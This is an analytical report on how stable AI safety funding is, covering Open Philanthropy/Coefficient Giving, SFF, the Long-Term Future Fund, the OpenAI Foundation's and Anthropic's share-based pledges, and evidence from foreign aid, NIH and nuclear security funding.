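The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the best check on the record of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, because it publishes yearly totals and its money has come mainly from a different donor, Jaan Tallinn. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Over those three years the coefficient of variation was about 0.09 and the largest fall was 15%. That is steadier than anything in Open Philanthropy's record but less steady than the UK institute's planned budgets. SFF's totals cover all causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the organisations SFF supported in 2025 from their websites and assigned 86% of the money, around $30 million, to AI.

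SFF's 2026 total rose to $64 million. Most of the rise came from Moskovitz, who joined the main round as a second funder and supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million it recommended. Tallinn supplied the other $34.1 million, almost exactly what the fund had recommended the year before. SFF had expected the round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, so applicants had no better warning of this increase than Coefficient Giving's grantees had of theirs.

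The Long-Term Future Fund mattered because it supported individuals and new projects that larger funders rarely looked at. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. It made about $6.7 million of grants in 2023, including about $4.3 million for AI safety. Manifund most recently estimated that the fund's total had fallen to $1.2 million by 2025. The fall is clear, but its size is uncertain because the fund had not published a report on its payments for a long time, and Manifund had earlier estimated $3 million. In August 2026 the fund announced that it was closing and would spend its last $2.8 million, approximately, on existing applicants and long-term projects.

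Part of the fund's trouble is that it was never fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022 and $3.1 million in 2023, nearly half of what the fund granted that year. Small applicants have other options. Manifund lists a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which expects to give about $4 million in 2026, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which made no grants in 2025 but expects to give $11 million. The combined budget of SFF's own fast-grant scheme has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. But grants that arrived a year later could not help a researcher who needed $25,000 in the middle of 2025.

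### How much depends on one funder

Coefficient Giving's share of the total has stayed above half in every year that can be compared. The table shows millions of dollars, using the outside count for 2023, which includes only three funders, and Manifund's figures for later years.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 46 | 409 | 1,000 |
| Other funders with a figure | 34 | 157 | 852 |
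| Largest funder's share | 57% | 72% | 54% |

The largest funder's 2023 share is probably too low, because the database missed some of its grants. Using the funder's own figure of $351 million for 2025 would lower its share that year only to 69%. The fall to 54% depends on several large funders giving as much as they expect to. One of them, the OpenAI Foundation, made no AI safety grants in 2025.

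Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the largest funder's share understates the danger. Lewars, who runs an advisory service for donors, acknowledges a conflict of interest in recommending that donors spread their money around. Lewars argues that the danger depends on whether anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest funder left, and that for many grantees nobody could. A single programme officer's judgement can then decide whether an organisation survives. Lewars also reports sitting in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan, which suggests that the dependence affects the work even while the funding continues.

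Lewars also writes that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. That was true for most funders in 2025, but Coefficient Giving gave about seven times as much as Longview Philanthropy, and in 2026 it is expected to give four times as much as the OpenAI Foundation. Even so, a funder giving a quarter as much could not take over all of Coefficient Giving's grantees.

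There are good arguments for having one big funder. New foundations would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers, and several funders may pay for the same project without knowing it. Lewars takes up a more serious objection to having many funders, the "unilateralist's curse". If any funder can back a project alone, a harmful project can go ahead with support from only the most optimistic one. Lewars replies that the danger is small with perhaps fifteen large funders who compare notes, and that a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake. This is persuasive about the quality of decisions, but whether extra funders would make funding steadier depends on where they get their money.

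Two arrangements give a grantee some, but not all, of what a second, independent funder would. In the SFF round, SFF's evaluators assessed applications for Moskovitz's money instead of Coefficient Giving's staff, so an applicant whom one group rejected had a second chance. But if Moskovitz's wealth fell sharply, both routes would suffer. The Long-Term Future Fund had the same weakness. Money that Coefficient Giving directs for donors besides Good Ventures comes from separate fortunes, but Coefficient Giving still does much of the judging. Those donors supplied about 15% of what it raised or directed across all causes in 2024, and more than $200 million of just over $1 billion in 2025.

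### The fall in Meta's shares

Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth comes mainly from Meta, Facebook's parent company, whose shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy responded with the pause and the higher standard for new grants described earlier. Any fund without a diversified endowment runs this ordinary market risk, and no creditor asked a grantee to return anything.

The effect of Meta's troubles on AI safety funding is hard to isolate because FTX failed in the same weeks. A reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* calculated that the funders it tracks gave 13% less to long-term and existential risks in 2024 than in 2022. Grants for animal welfare fell more, by 23%. The 80% drop in technical AI safety grants outside evaluations is far larger, and at first sight it looks like a result of Meta's bad year.

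Lack of money was probably not the main reason Open Philanthropy's technical grants were low. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023 and were at a record high early in 2024, yet the grants stayed low for the rest of that year. Open Philanthropy itself attributed the low spending to difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants. It concluded that its spending had been "too slow" and that it was now catching up.

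At Coefficient Giving, the small number of people able to choose grants seems to have limited giving more than the donor's wealth did for two years running. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, moved to other work in 2024. A search for a senior outsider with extensive technical experience failed, and Peter Favaloro took over late that year. The new team published a detailed call for proposals, the funder simplified its approvals for that call, and grants tripled within a year. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on its growth.

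Other funders covered some of the gap. SFF granted $33 million in 2023, about three times its 2019 to 2022 average as estimated from its lifetime total, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund began making grants that September. Nobody has matched these grants to the applications that Open Philanthropy turned down, so the amount they replaced is unknown. SFF's larger total would also have done little for groups that its evaluators did not favor.

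### Subjects that Good Ventures stopped funding

The second shock came in 2024, when Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it would no longer fund certain subjects. These included "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals. Good Ventures also stopped supporting Lightcone and other work close to the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. These cuts were not caused by a lack of money. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants took up the donors' attention and hurt their reputation, as well as costing them money.

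The donor's change of mind did not affect most AI safety research, and the total budget for that research soon rose steeply. The increase did not help the groups the donor no longer wanted to fund, though their work had not become worse and Open Philanthropy, the donor's adviser, had not necessarily changed its view of them. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its grants no longer simply reflected its leaders' own recommendations, because different donors had different preferences and limits. The US institute similarly kept its budget but lost part of its purpose.

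Replacement funders appeared for both kinds of work. Longview set up a private fund for digital minds. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026 across its interests, lists the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. But Longview's fund has no public page and publishes no total, and Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, so it is impossible to tell whether the new money equals what Good Ventures used to give.

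Moskovitz's position has since softened, at least in practice. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, expected about $5 million from Moskovitz for its first round and $10 million over the first year if all went well. Lightcone was helping to decide where some of Moskovitz's money should go, two years after losing his support. The reversal is good news for people who rely on such gifts, but it also shows how much their funding depends on one couple's changing views.

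In a passage Lewars quotes, Coefficient Giving says it can typically point other donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Such a large difference probably means that some good projects are closed to Good Ventures or need support from another funder as well.

Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and by late 2025 they wanted to spend it faster, according to GiveWell. AI safety groups benefit from this now, but under that plan the funding cannot be permanent, and faster spending will use it up sooner unless the fortune grows just as quickly.

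### Taxes and political pressure

Politics can also affect private donors, because legislators set the rules under which they give. American foundations pay a flat tax of 1.39% on their net investment income. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that would have raised the rate for large foundations to 2.78% for those with at least $50 million in assets, 5% from $250 million and 10% from $5 billion. The Senate dropped the increase, and the act that President Trump signed on July 4 kept the 1.39% rate.

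Suppose a foundation has $6 billion and earns 5% on it, or $300 million a year. Its tax would have risen from about $4 million to $30 million. If it gave away $300 million a year and took the whole increase out of its grants, they would have fallen by roughly 9%. Grantees would have noticed the cut, but the fall in Meta's shares threatened their donor's wealth far more. The tax also would not have applied to money that a donor had not yet put into a foundation. A living donor who keeps most of their fortune outside a foundation is therefore less exposed to this kind of law than an endowed foundation, though the foundation is steadier in most other respects.

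The administration has other ways to pressure donors. In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum on political violence that told federal investigators to look into the funders of groups involved in it, and told the tax authorities to make sure that tax-exempt organisations were not financing such violence. The memorandum was not about AI, but it matters here because an investigation can harm a foundation even if no charge follows. The foundation has to hire lawyers and preserve documents, and its partners may keep their distance.

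In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy reported the rise of an organised and vocal lobby against AI safety regulation, and admitted that it had not foreseen how strong the reaction would be. Its chief executive wondered whether safety advocates had overreached, and thought that the first version of a Californian safety bill had mobilised some thoughtful opponents. This opposition did not directly take money away from the field, but it made grants for policy work more contentious than grants for technical research, and so easier for a cautious donor to give up.

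The funders have begun to adapt. Open Philanthropy planned to hire a director of government relations in 2025. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that any shares it or Good Ventures buys in companies working on AI or biosecurity will go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. This guards against the charge that the donors profit from the AI policies their grantees recommend. Astralis refuses money from AI companies, their employees, and political parties active in AI policy.

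SFF's response affected grantees more directly. The company that runs its rounds now declines to recommend work that it expects to "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In 2026 it also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. The panel could not veto grants, although the company's earlier messages had wrongly suggested that it could. The company's head admitted that the process had caused confusion and delay, and that some applicants the evaluators wanted to fund did not get grants through the round.

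## Pledges backed by shares in AI companies

Much of the growth that AI safety groups expect over the next few years depends on shares in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic, its founders and its staff had promised good causes shares worth about $260 billion at late-November prices. The OpenAI Foundation has committed another $25 billion. The thirteen funders in Manifund's digest expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, so 1% of the pledged Anthropic shares would more than double that. But none of the pledges specifies an amount for AI safety, and by December 2026 very little of the stock had been turned into grants.

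### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. At the same time it announced what the foundation calls an "initial $25 billion commitment across two programs". One programme is for life sciences and curing diseases. The other, "AI resilience", is for practical technical work on "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". The announcement did not divide the money between the two or give a date for spending it.

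It is unclear how much of the $25 billion is for AI safety. DHInsights, which covers health technology, described the whole sum as a commitment to health, which would leave nothing for safety. That is unfounded, but so is counting half of it as safety money. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that protects power grids, hospitals and banks. AI resilience could therefore include alignment research, but it could also include a great deal of ordinary cyber defence.

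In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum also covers jobs and community programmes, which are outside the two programmes in the $25 billion commitment. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the $1 billion would go towards work on AI's effects on mental health, especially children's.

The Foundation's giving has grown quickly from a very low base. It made about $41 million of grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and Manifund found no AI safety grants among them. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. It met its March target about four months early if approvals count, but not if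 only payments do. Some of the money is for other causes, such as the $50 million that 163 local nonprofits will share for community services, the arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Manifund's figures imply that about $250 million of the Foundation's 2026 giving will go to AI safety.

Even if all $1 billion counted towards the $25 billion, the Foundation would need 25 years at that rate to keep its promise. It signs binding agreements with individual grantees, but the $25 billion pledge is a public statement that names no recipient who could demand the money.

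The Foundation can afford the pledge. At the end of 2025 its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times report on the tax filing that gives these figures. Because the pledge is a fixed sum in dollars, a fall in OpenAI's value would not automatically shrink it. The equity alone would have to lose about 82% of its value before it was worth less than the $25 billion pledged. The bigger uncertainties are how fast the Foundation will spend and what it will count as resilience.

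### What Anthropic's founders, staff and company have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged a fraction of their shares rather than a fixed sum. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that they had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). In October the company repeated the pledge in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The new wording covers "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). This leaves out any wealth they hold outside Anthropic, though for now the difference is probably small.

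The founders are not obliged to follow through. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Anthropic describes the pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The money is for "philanthropic causes", which need not include AI safety. Amodei presented the pledge mainly as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth. As an early sign of the founders' interests, Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the US Treasury Secretary said at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

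The value of this pledge grew more than fivefold in ten months, although its terms barely changed and no founder promised to give away a larger fraction. In January Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By October it was worth $79 billion at the latest private share price, and in November $112 billion at the price of the public offering.

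Anthropic's staff have made firmer pledges. About half of them take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company will add about $53 billion, according to Canelakes. The roughly 5,300 staff reportedly hold $232 billion of equity in total (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). They have therefore pledged roughly a tenth of their holdings.

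The company has also put 846.8 million of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people, and gives the effects of AI on workers as an example. Anthropic says it keeps AI safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The fund may still support outside safety research, but that is uncertain.

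| Pledge | Size | Period | Part for AI safety | Binding? | Paid by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | none stated | not specified; some of "AI resilience" | only once it signs a grant agreement | hundreds of millions at most |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, $112 billion at the offering price | none stated | not specified | no | no total published |
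| Anthropic's staff, with company match | about $76 billion at $95 a share | none stated | each donor's choice | once a charity owns the shares | no total published |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | about $74 billion at $87.64 a share | none stated | not specified | the company owns the fund | no payout timetable |

Anthropic has made separate gifts from other money, including a $50 million pledge to Bay Area nonprofits, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI, and $200 million for work on AI and employment. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift comes closest to AI safety, but it pays for political advocacy, not research.

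### From shares to grants

Donated shares must be sold before a laboratory can use them to pay its staff. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its donors can now sell their shares on a public market, once any restrictions on them end. OpenAI's shares still seem to be privately held. When Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a listing in June, Fortune (2026) reported that it had done so before OpenAI. Holders of private shares can sell them to an investor or back to the company, but such sales usually need the company's consent and happen only when the company arranges them.

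Lock-up agreements stop insiders from selling shares for a set time after an offering, so that they don't flood the market. Most holders of Anthropic shares face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end in mid-May 2027, or sooner if the company has published its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up runs for up to 365 days, until November 2027, though they can release a portion about halfway through. Many employees cannot even give away most of their shares before the spring.

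The donor then has to transfer the shares to a charity. Many staff will probably use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets them take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The transfer is irrevocable, but no law requires such an account to pay out anything in a given year, whereas an American private foundation generally has to distribute about 5% of its assets annually. Years can therefore pass between the transfer and the first grant. A company can also record an expense for charitable giving before the grants are made. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that Anthropic had already shown prospective investors a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

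Finally, somebody has to choose the recipients. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Kumar Garg, head of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and not "an automatic step". The slump in Open Philanthropy's technical grants showed that distributing money has already been difficult in AI safety.

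The steps involved in giving can spread a gift out over time even when the donor doesn't have to wait to sell shares. Anthropic pledged $50 million for the Bay Area to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, to be spent through 2027. The first payments, to four local charities, totaled $500,000, or 1% of the pledge. A founder's gift to an AI safety group could easily take until 2028 to arrive if the founder waits for the lock-up to end and then sets up a foundation.

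### What a fall in the share price does

Anthropic's first days of trading showed the risk on a small scale. The shares opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17, and fell 8.5% the next day. That day's fall took about $7 billion off the value of the Public Benefit Fund, nearly four times what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give AI safety this year. By November 23 the price was $87.64. The company's fund, the staff pledges and the match were then worth about $144 billion together, down from $156 billion at the $95 price TechCrunch had used four days earlier.

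A foundation that holds $10 billion in one company's shares and pays out 5% a year gives $500 million annually. If the shares fall by 60% and stay there, the holding is worth $4 billion and the annual payout drops to $200 million. Meta's shares, on which Good Ventures depends, fell by slightly more than 60% in 2022.

Many foundations soften such shocks by paying out a percentage of their average value over several years. If the foundation in the example uses a three-year average, the average in the first year after the fall still includes two good years, so it is $8 billion and the 5% payout is $400 million. A year later the average includes only one good year and drops to $6 billion, which reduces the payout to $300 million. In the third year the average includes no good years, so the payout reflects the full fall.

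| | Value of the shares | Payout at 5% of current value | Payout at 5% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $10 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| First year after | $4 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| Second year after | $4 billion | $200 million | $300 million |
| Third year after | $4 billion | $200 million | $200 million |

Over these four years, smoothing lowers the coefficient of variation from 0.47 to 0.32, but the largest fall is 60% either way. Smoothing does delay the fall, which is valuable because a grantee with two years' warning can look for other funders or stop hiring. Many of the Future Fund's grantees had no warning.

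The table leaves out a cost of smoothing. The foundation pays $300 million more over the three years than it would have under the simpler rule, and has to sell extra shares at the low price to do so. Those shares would have been worth $750 million if the price later recovered completely. A foundation that expects a recovery therefore has a reason to abandon its smoothing rule when its grantees most need it.

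The value of a pledge also depends on whether it promises a percentage of equity or a fixed sum. If Anthropic's shares fell by 60% from the offering price, the founders could give away 80% of their equity, as promised, and deliver $45 billion instead of $112 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, which pledged a fixed sum, would still owe $25 billion after a similar fall in OpenAI's shares.

### Money that rises and falls with the industry

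Taylor has presented the link between OpenAI's success and the Foundation's wealth as an advantage, since a more valuable company can pay for more charity. But the Foundation's wealth would also shrink if the company did badly. How much this would harm AI safety depends on why the shares fell. If progress in AI had stalled, the most serious risks would probably be further off, and the field could manage with less money. Funding that grows when AI advances quickly could even be a sensible hedge. But if the shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, or because governments had responded with strict rules, demand for safety research and testing would rise as the money ran short. A fall caused by high interest rates would reduce the money without changing the need for it.

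Funding from AI shares may also discourage criticism of AI companies. A successful campaign to slow AI development would probably reduce the value of the shares that funded it. A donor who works at Anthropic also has a salary, unsold shares and relationships with colleagues at stake. These interests can influence grantees without any threat, because applicants can guess what a funder would dislike, as Lewars saw charities do with Coefficient Giving. Evidence either way is hard to find because a group that drops a critical project before applying leaves no record of it.

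Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action counts against the simplest version of this worry, because an AI company was funding a campaign for AI safeguards. But Amodei supports regulation of the leading AI companies, so the gift is poor evidence that Anthropic's money would support people who want to stop the company's work. None of the equity in the Public Benefit Fund can go to lobbying or political giving, which removes a possible source of money for groups seeking stricter laws.

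Donors have already given some of their shares to charities and cannot take them back after a quarrel or a bad year. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. By contrast, FTX kept its Anthropic stake in the business, and the stake went to pay creditors. Giving shares away does not protect grantees from a fall in the share price, though. Donors also keep much of their influence, since those with donor-advised accounts still recommend the grants.

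Selling the shares and diversifying protects more directly against a falling price. If the foundation in the example had moved half its money into a broad fund that fell by 20%, it would have had $6 billion left and could have paid $300 million instead of $200 million. It would also have had less to lose from criticism of the company. Even other technology shares would have helped Anthropic's holders on November 23, when the Nasdaq index rose by about 6% and Anthropic fell by 1.4%. The lock-ups rule out most such sales for now. The Public Benefit Fund may also become more concentrated, since it is designed to add shares when the price has risen and Anthropic has announced no plan to sell any.

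Independent grantmakers offer some protection against pressure on critics. An Anthropic employee can give to a pooled fund whose staff choose the grants, so the recipients don't have to please the employee. Thousands of separate donors are also unlikely to all lose interest in a subject at once, whereas Good Ventures, which depends on one couple's preferences, lost interest in digital minds. But having many donors does little to protect against a fall in the share price, because donors who hold the same shares would all lose money together.

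The founders can give away shares and lose almost no power, which is unusual. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own together has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. Each founder, according to Sataua, keeps a place in that company by retaining just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. Many founders delay giving because they fear losing control, and this arrangement removes that reason for delay. A group that took a founder's money and criticised Anthropic would therefore be criticising a company that its donor still helped to run.

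### What a pledge can show about durability

A public pledge is some evidence of a donor's intentions. It makes backing out embarrassing and gives journalists and employees a figure to compare with later gifts. The founders have also stood by their pledge as its cost to them rose fivefold, which is mildly encouraging. They reaffirmed it in October, when they could have left it out of the filing. But they have not yet had to give up most of the shares, so standing by the pledge has been easy so far.

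The history of such promises is discouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". By one count, only 36% of the original Giving Pledge signatories who have since died had given away the half of their wealth they promised. Soskis thinks this generation may give faster, because people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have less reason to save their money for later. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, also expects them to give sooner than earlier donors did, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

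Pledges don't show how donors will behave in a bad year, and these were all made during a boom. It is also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety, because global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for the same windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has already secured investment to expand its supply of mobile phones so it can reach more people. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects more support for animal causes but told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

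An AI safety group deciding whether to hire in 2027 would be wise to count only money in a signed grant agreement. The year covered by the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion commitment ends in March, and the amount it has paid by then will be better evidence of its reliability than the amount it has approved. Anthropic's staff lock-up ends by mid-May, after which employees can turn their pledges into grants if they choose. The lock-up will no longer restrict the founders after November 2027, so it would not explain a failure to name recipients or a timetable by November 2028.

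## What studies of other fields show about unstable funding

The US and UK institutes are about three years old, and few AI safety funders have been giving for more than ten years. Foreign aid, medical research and nuclear security have much longer funding records. Researchers have studied what happened in these fields when donors held money back, when a budget stopped growing and when a major foundation left.

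### Foreign aid and the value of a promise

*Volatility of Development Aid* (Bulíř and Hamann, 2007), a study by two economists at the International Monetary Fund, compared the aid that 76 countries received between 1975 and 2003 with the revenue their governments raised themselves. The economists removed the long-term trend from each country's aid and revenue, then divided the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the detrended aid by that of the detrended revenue. Unlike the coefficient of variation, this measure doesn't count steady growth as instability.

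In the median country, the variance of aid was 6.2 times that of revenue when both were measured as shares of national income, and 2.5 times in constant dollars per person. Typical swings in aid were therefore about 2.5 or 1.6 times as large as those in revenue (the square roots of the variance ratios). Aid was steadier than revenue in only three of the 76 countries on the first measure and 16 on the second, mostly because revenue in those countries was unusually erratic.

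The study compares money that recipients raised themselves with money that somebody else could withhold. It doesn't compare public money with private money, because most of this aid came from governments and official lenders. An independent AI safety laboratory is in the weaker position because it relies on money that others could withhold, whether its grants come from the National Science Foundation or Coefficient Giving. The UK institute is part of a government department, so it is closer to a programme that a country funds from its own taxes.

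Donors' promises were also unreliable. Bulíř and Hamann's earlier paper, *Aid Volatility* (2003), found that commitments were of little or no use in predicting what donors would pay. The 2007 paper examined long-term loans, because nobody had compiled full records of promised aid, and found that lenders promised about 40% more than they paid out. At that rate, a promise of $100 million brings in about $71 million. The poorest countries received only about half of what lenders had promised, while the richest in the sample received nearly all.

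Timing probably explains little of this gap. A lender can record a large loan in one year and pay it out over several, but these differences should mostly even out over 29 years. Lenders may also hold money back when a borrower misses policy conditions, so some of the shortfall reflects the borrower's conduct. The study is therefore a reason not to count the pledges of AI company shareholders as income, but it doesn't provide a rate for discounting them.

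Donors tried to fix the problem in 1999, when they began organising aid around national plans for reducing poverty, partly to coordinate with one another. Over the next four years aid became no steadier in the median country and much less steady in a few others. Bulíř and Hamann acknowledge that it might have been worse without the reform, but their results give little reason to expect that AI safety funders will make grants steadier just by coordinating.

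### A boom followed by a freeze

Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then nearly froze it. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, the economists Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that the rapid rise and later slowdown had created "substantial adjustment problems". They gave a shorter account in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008).

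Adjusted for the rising cost of research, NIH spending grew by 66% during the doubling and had fallen 10.9% from its peak by 2007. That left spending about 48% above where it started, although Freeman and Van Reenen, who report these increases and decreases, write that the fall largely undid the increase. Researchers were in crisis even though their field had far more money than ten years earlier.

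NIH made 20% fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003, but applications kept rising because researchers who feared losing their laboratories submitted more proposals. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. NIH also cut the number of senior scientists running its own laboratories by 9%. The end of the boom most hurt researchers who had trained during it and were looking for their first independent jobs.

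The explanation comes from a standard model of business investment, in which hiring depends on how fast a budget is growing, not on its size. Suppose a field has 100 research posts, funders add 20 a year for three years, and training programmes expand to supply 20 new people a year. If funding then stays level at 160 posts, there are no new posts, and graduates can compete only for the jobs of people who leave. A whole year's graduates may find no work even though funding never fell.

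AI safety has grown faster than medical research did. Coefficient Giving's commitments have risen about sixfold in two years, and some of that money pays for training programmes. One funder dominates the field, as NIH dominates American medical research. A level budget in 2028 could therefore be hard on newcomers. But AI companies hire people with similar skills, and most newcomers will have spent much less time training than a biologist does.

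Freeman and Van Reenen recommend growing gradually, because costs rise more than proportionately when a field expands quickly. They found that published medical research did not surge when its funding did. They also accept that a sharp increase is sometimes right, and a funder who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years could reasonably accept some waste. Their other proposal would suit such a funder better. They suggest that each grant include extra money that the recipient must save and spend on supporting researchers when funding levels off.

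Their evidence is mostly descriptive. They had no similar agency with slower budget growth to compare with the NIH, and some of the problems they describe began before its budget doubled. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had already risen from 35 in 1970 to 37 in the mid-1980s, and it was almost 43 by 2005.

### A gap of one month

A late grant can do damage even if it is paid in full. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories whose main NIH grant came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018, looking only at successful renewals. In more than a fifth of these, the new money arrived over 30 days after the old money ran out.

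The researchers linked the grants to university payrolls and then to tax records, which let them follow everyone in a laboratory, including students and technicians. They compared how careers changed after a funding interruption with how careers changed over the same period in laboratories whose money arrived on time. This method works if the two groups would have developed alike without the interruption, and they had developed alike before the grants expired.

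In laboratories with a single grant of this kind, an interruption made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the people pushed out seem to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who stayed and kept working earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. The interruptions affected students and postdoctoral researchers most and did not affect professors' jobs.

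Funding interruptions of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One laboratory head described a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came. Only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year, so staff cannot know that the grant will be renewed, and they start looking for other jobs when the money stops.

This is the strongest of the studies on public money, and its findings fit AI safety well in one respect. Many AI safety groups are small and depend on each grant being renewed on time, and for part of early 2026 the US institute's parent agency received its money 15 days' worth at a time. None of the measures based on yearly totals would show a 30-day gap. The fall in earnings probably doesn't apply to AI safety, because a researcher who leaves for an AI company may well earn more. The gap would then harm the researcher less and the employer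 more.

Staff in laboratories with several NIH grants suffered no measurable harm from an interruption. The grants all came from the same funder, but the staff were protected because the grants did not all run out together. An AI safety group could get similar protection by asking Coefficient Giving for two grants that end in different years, but it would still have no other funder if Coefficient Giving left the field.

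### The federal science cuts since 2025

The American science cuts of 2025 and 2026 are too recent for a study that follows careers for five years, but they do show how far philanthropists can replace public money. Foundations and other nonprofits provided about 15% of the nearly $115 billion that American universities and research institutions received for research in 2023, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*. Counting income from older gifts, such as university endowments, raises the share to about 21%.

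Some philanthropies responded to the cuts by extending grants for the students and postdoctoral researchers they already supported. Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, told Physics Today that philanthropies could "fill gaps, not gulfs". Philanthropists provide about $17 billion of the $115 billion in total research funding, or 15 per cent. To replace even a tenth of the total, or $11.5 billion, they would have to increase their giving by two-thirds.

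In AI safety the positions are reversed, because philanthropists give far more than governments do. Donors could easily match the US institute's budget, but they could not give a private laboratory the institute's official standing. Governments would find it much harder to replace Coefficient Giving's funding, because that would take about ten times what they spend on the two institutes.

Cynthia Friend, president of the Kavli Foundation, also argues that philanthropists do the most good by paying for unproven ideas until government agencies are willing to take them on. This depends on the agencies having money when an idea is ready. If agency budgets shrink, philanthropists must either keep paying or let successful projects end.

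### A foundation leaves nuclear security

The nearest philanthropic parallel to AI safety is probably nuclear security, a small field that addresses a catastrophic risk and relies on a few foundations to fund research and policy work. According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), private funders gave the field about $47 million a year, of which about $15 million, or about a third, came from the MacArthur Foundation. Coefficient Giving provides a larger share of AI safety philanthropy, at over half.

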